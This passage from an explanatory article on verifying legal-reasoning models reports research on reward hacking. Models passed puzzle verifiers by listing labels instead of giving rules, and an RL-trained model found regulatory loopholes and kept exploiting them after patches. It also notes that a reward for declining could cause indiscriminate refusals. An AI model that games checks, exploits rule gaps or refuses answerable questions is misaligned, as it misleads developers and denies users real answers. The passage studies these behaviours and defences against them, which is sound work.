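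A developer could use this check in a reward, but only for contradictions. Across the six models, it wrongly reported a contradiction in 2.5% of the unaltered cases, but it reported a missing fact in 80% of them. Some of those reports are defensible, since SARA's short descriptions leave out details such as a taxpayer's age. But rewarding a model for declining whenever the check reported a missing fact would encourage it to indiscriminately decline questions that have a computed answer.

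### Listing the cases instead of the rule

No experiment appears to have compared a legal reward that checks altered facts with one that doesn't. The nearest controlled evidence comes from logic puzzles. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) gave models descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and asked for a rule that explained the labels. A valid rule might be "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual verifier runs the model's rule on the same trains and compares the results with the labels.

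Some models passed by listing each train's label, such as "train 0 is eastbound". Others disguised the list as a rule that named particular cars. To detect this, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars, kept their colours and other properties, and ran the same output again. A real rule still works, but a list fails because the old names no longer occur.

On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 produced 4 of these shortcuts and GPT-5 nano produced 368. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort, and 83 at its highest. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a real rule for 3% and used a shortcut for 74%. Models trained without rewards from automatic verifiers produced no shortcuts, but neither did two OLMo-3 models trained with such rewards. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, so these comparisons can't establish what causes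 the shortcuts.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model identically, except that one copy's verifier used the original names and the other's used the renamed trains. With the original names, the rewards under the two checks began to diverge after about 250 steps and were about 3.5 points apart, out of a possible 10, by step 500. With the renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero. Changing the verifier prevented the reward hacking, though each condition had only one run.

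The legal equivalent would be a program that lists the answers to the worked examples in its test suite, such as "no permit" for exactly 10 hours and "no permit" for exactly 30 hours with a stray. Such a program would pass the tests in *Closing the Loop* without containing the 24-hour rule. Renaming the tenant wouldn't expose it, because the list refers to hours, not names. The verifier would have to change the hours too, for example to 11 and 29, and compute new answers from a trusted version of the statute.

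### Exploiting rules that are exact

Even a perfect translation of a statute into a program preserves the statute's gaps. If the 24 hours must be continuous, a tenant could hand a dog to a neighbour for five minutes every evening and never need a permit. The program's output would be correct, although the legislature probably didn't intend this result. Rewarding a model for describing the gap isn't necessarily a mistake, since finding lawful ways around a rule is part of a lawyer's job. The concern is greater when the reward depends on what a plan achieves under the rules.

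In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied that situation in 72 simulated settings. Thirty-two used real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes, and the rest were invented. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to write plans that scored well under each set of rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Another language model simulated the results. Whenever a plan exploited a gap, the researchers added a rule to close it and continued training.

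In the historical settings, the trained model's plans matched 61% of the real amendments that had closed loopholes, and 91% of the exploits it found matched one of those amendments. But sampling many plans from the untrained model matched 54% of the amendments, so training added only about 7 percentage points. The model may also have remembered some of these loopholes, which were public knowledge. In the settings rewritten as fictional worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one, at 61% against 52%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models can find such loopholes when they optimise for a result than that reinforcement learning teaches them to.

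Stronger penalties for bad outcomes delayed the first exploit but barely reduced the number the model eventually found. The most effective of several training changes lowered the share of known loopholes the model found in three high-stakes settings from 70% to 57%. When the researchers asked the model to review its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the exploits.

Adding rules didn't solve the problem either. In five settings with longer training, the model kept finding gaps, and some later plans followed the wording of the new rules while using the same exploit. A developer who repairs a fidelity reward one bad answer at a time could have the same problem. These results come from simulations in which language models also judged the plans, but the judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled matches between exploits and amendments.
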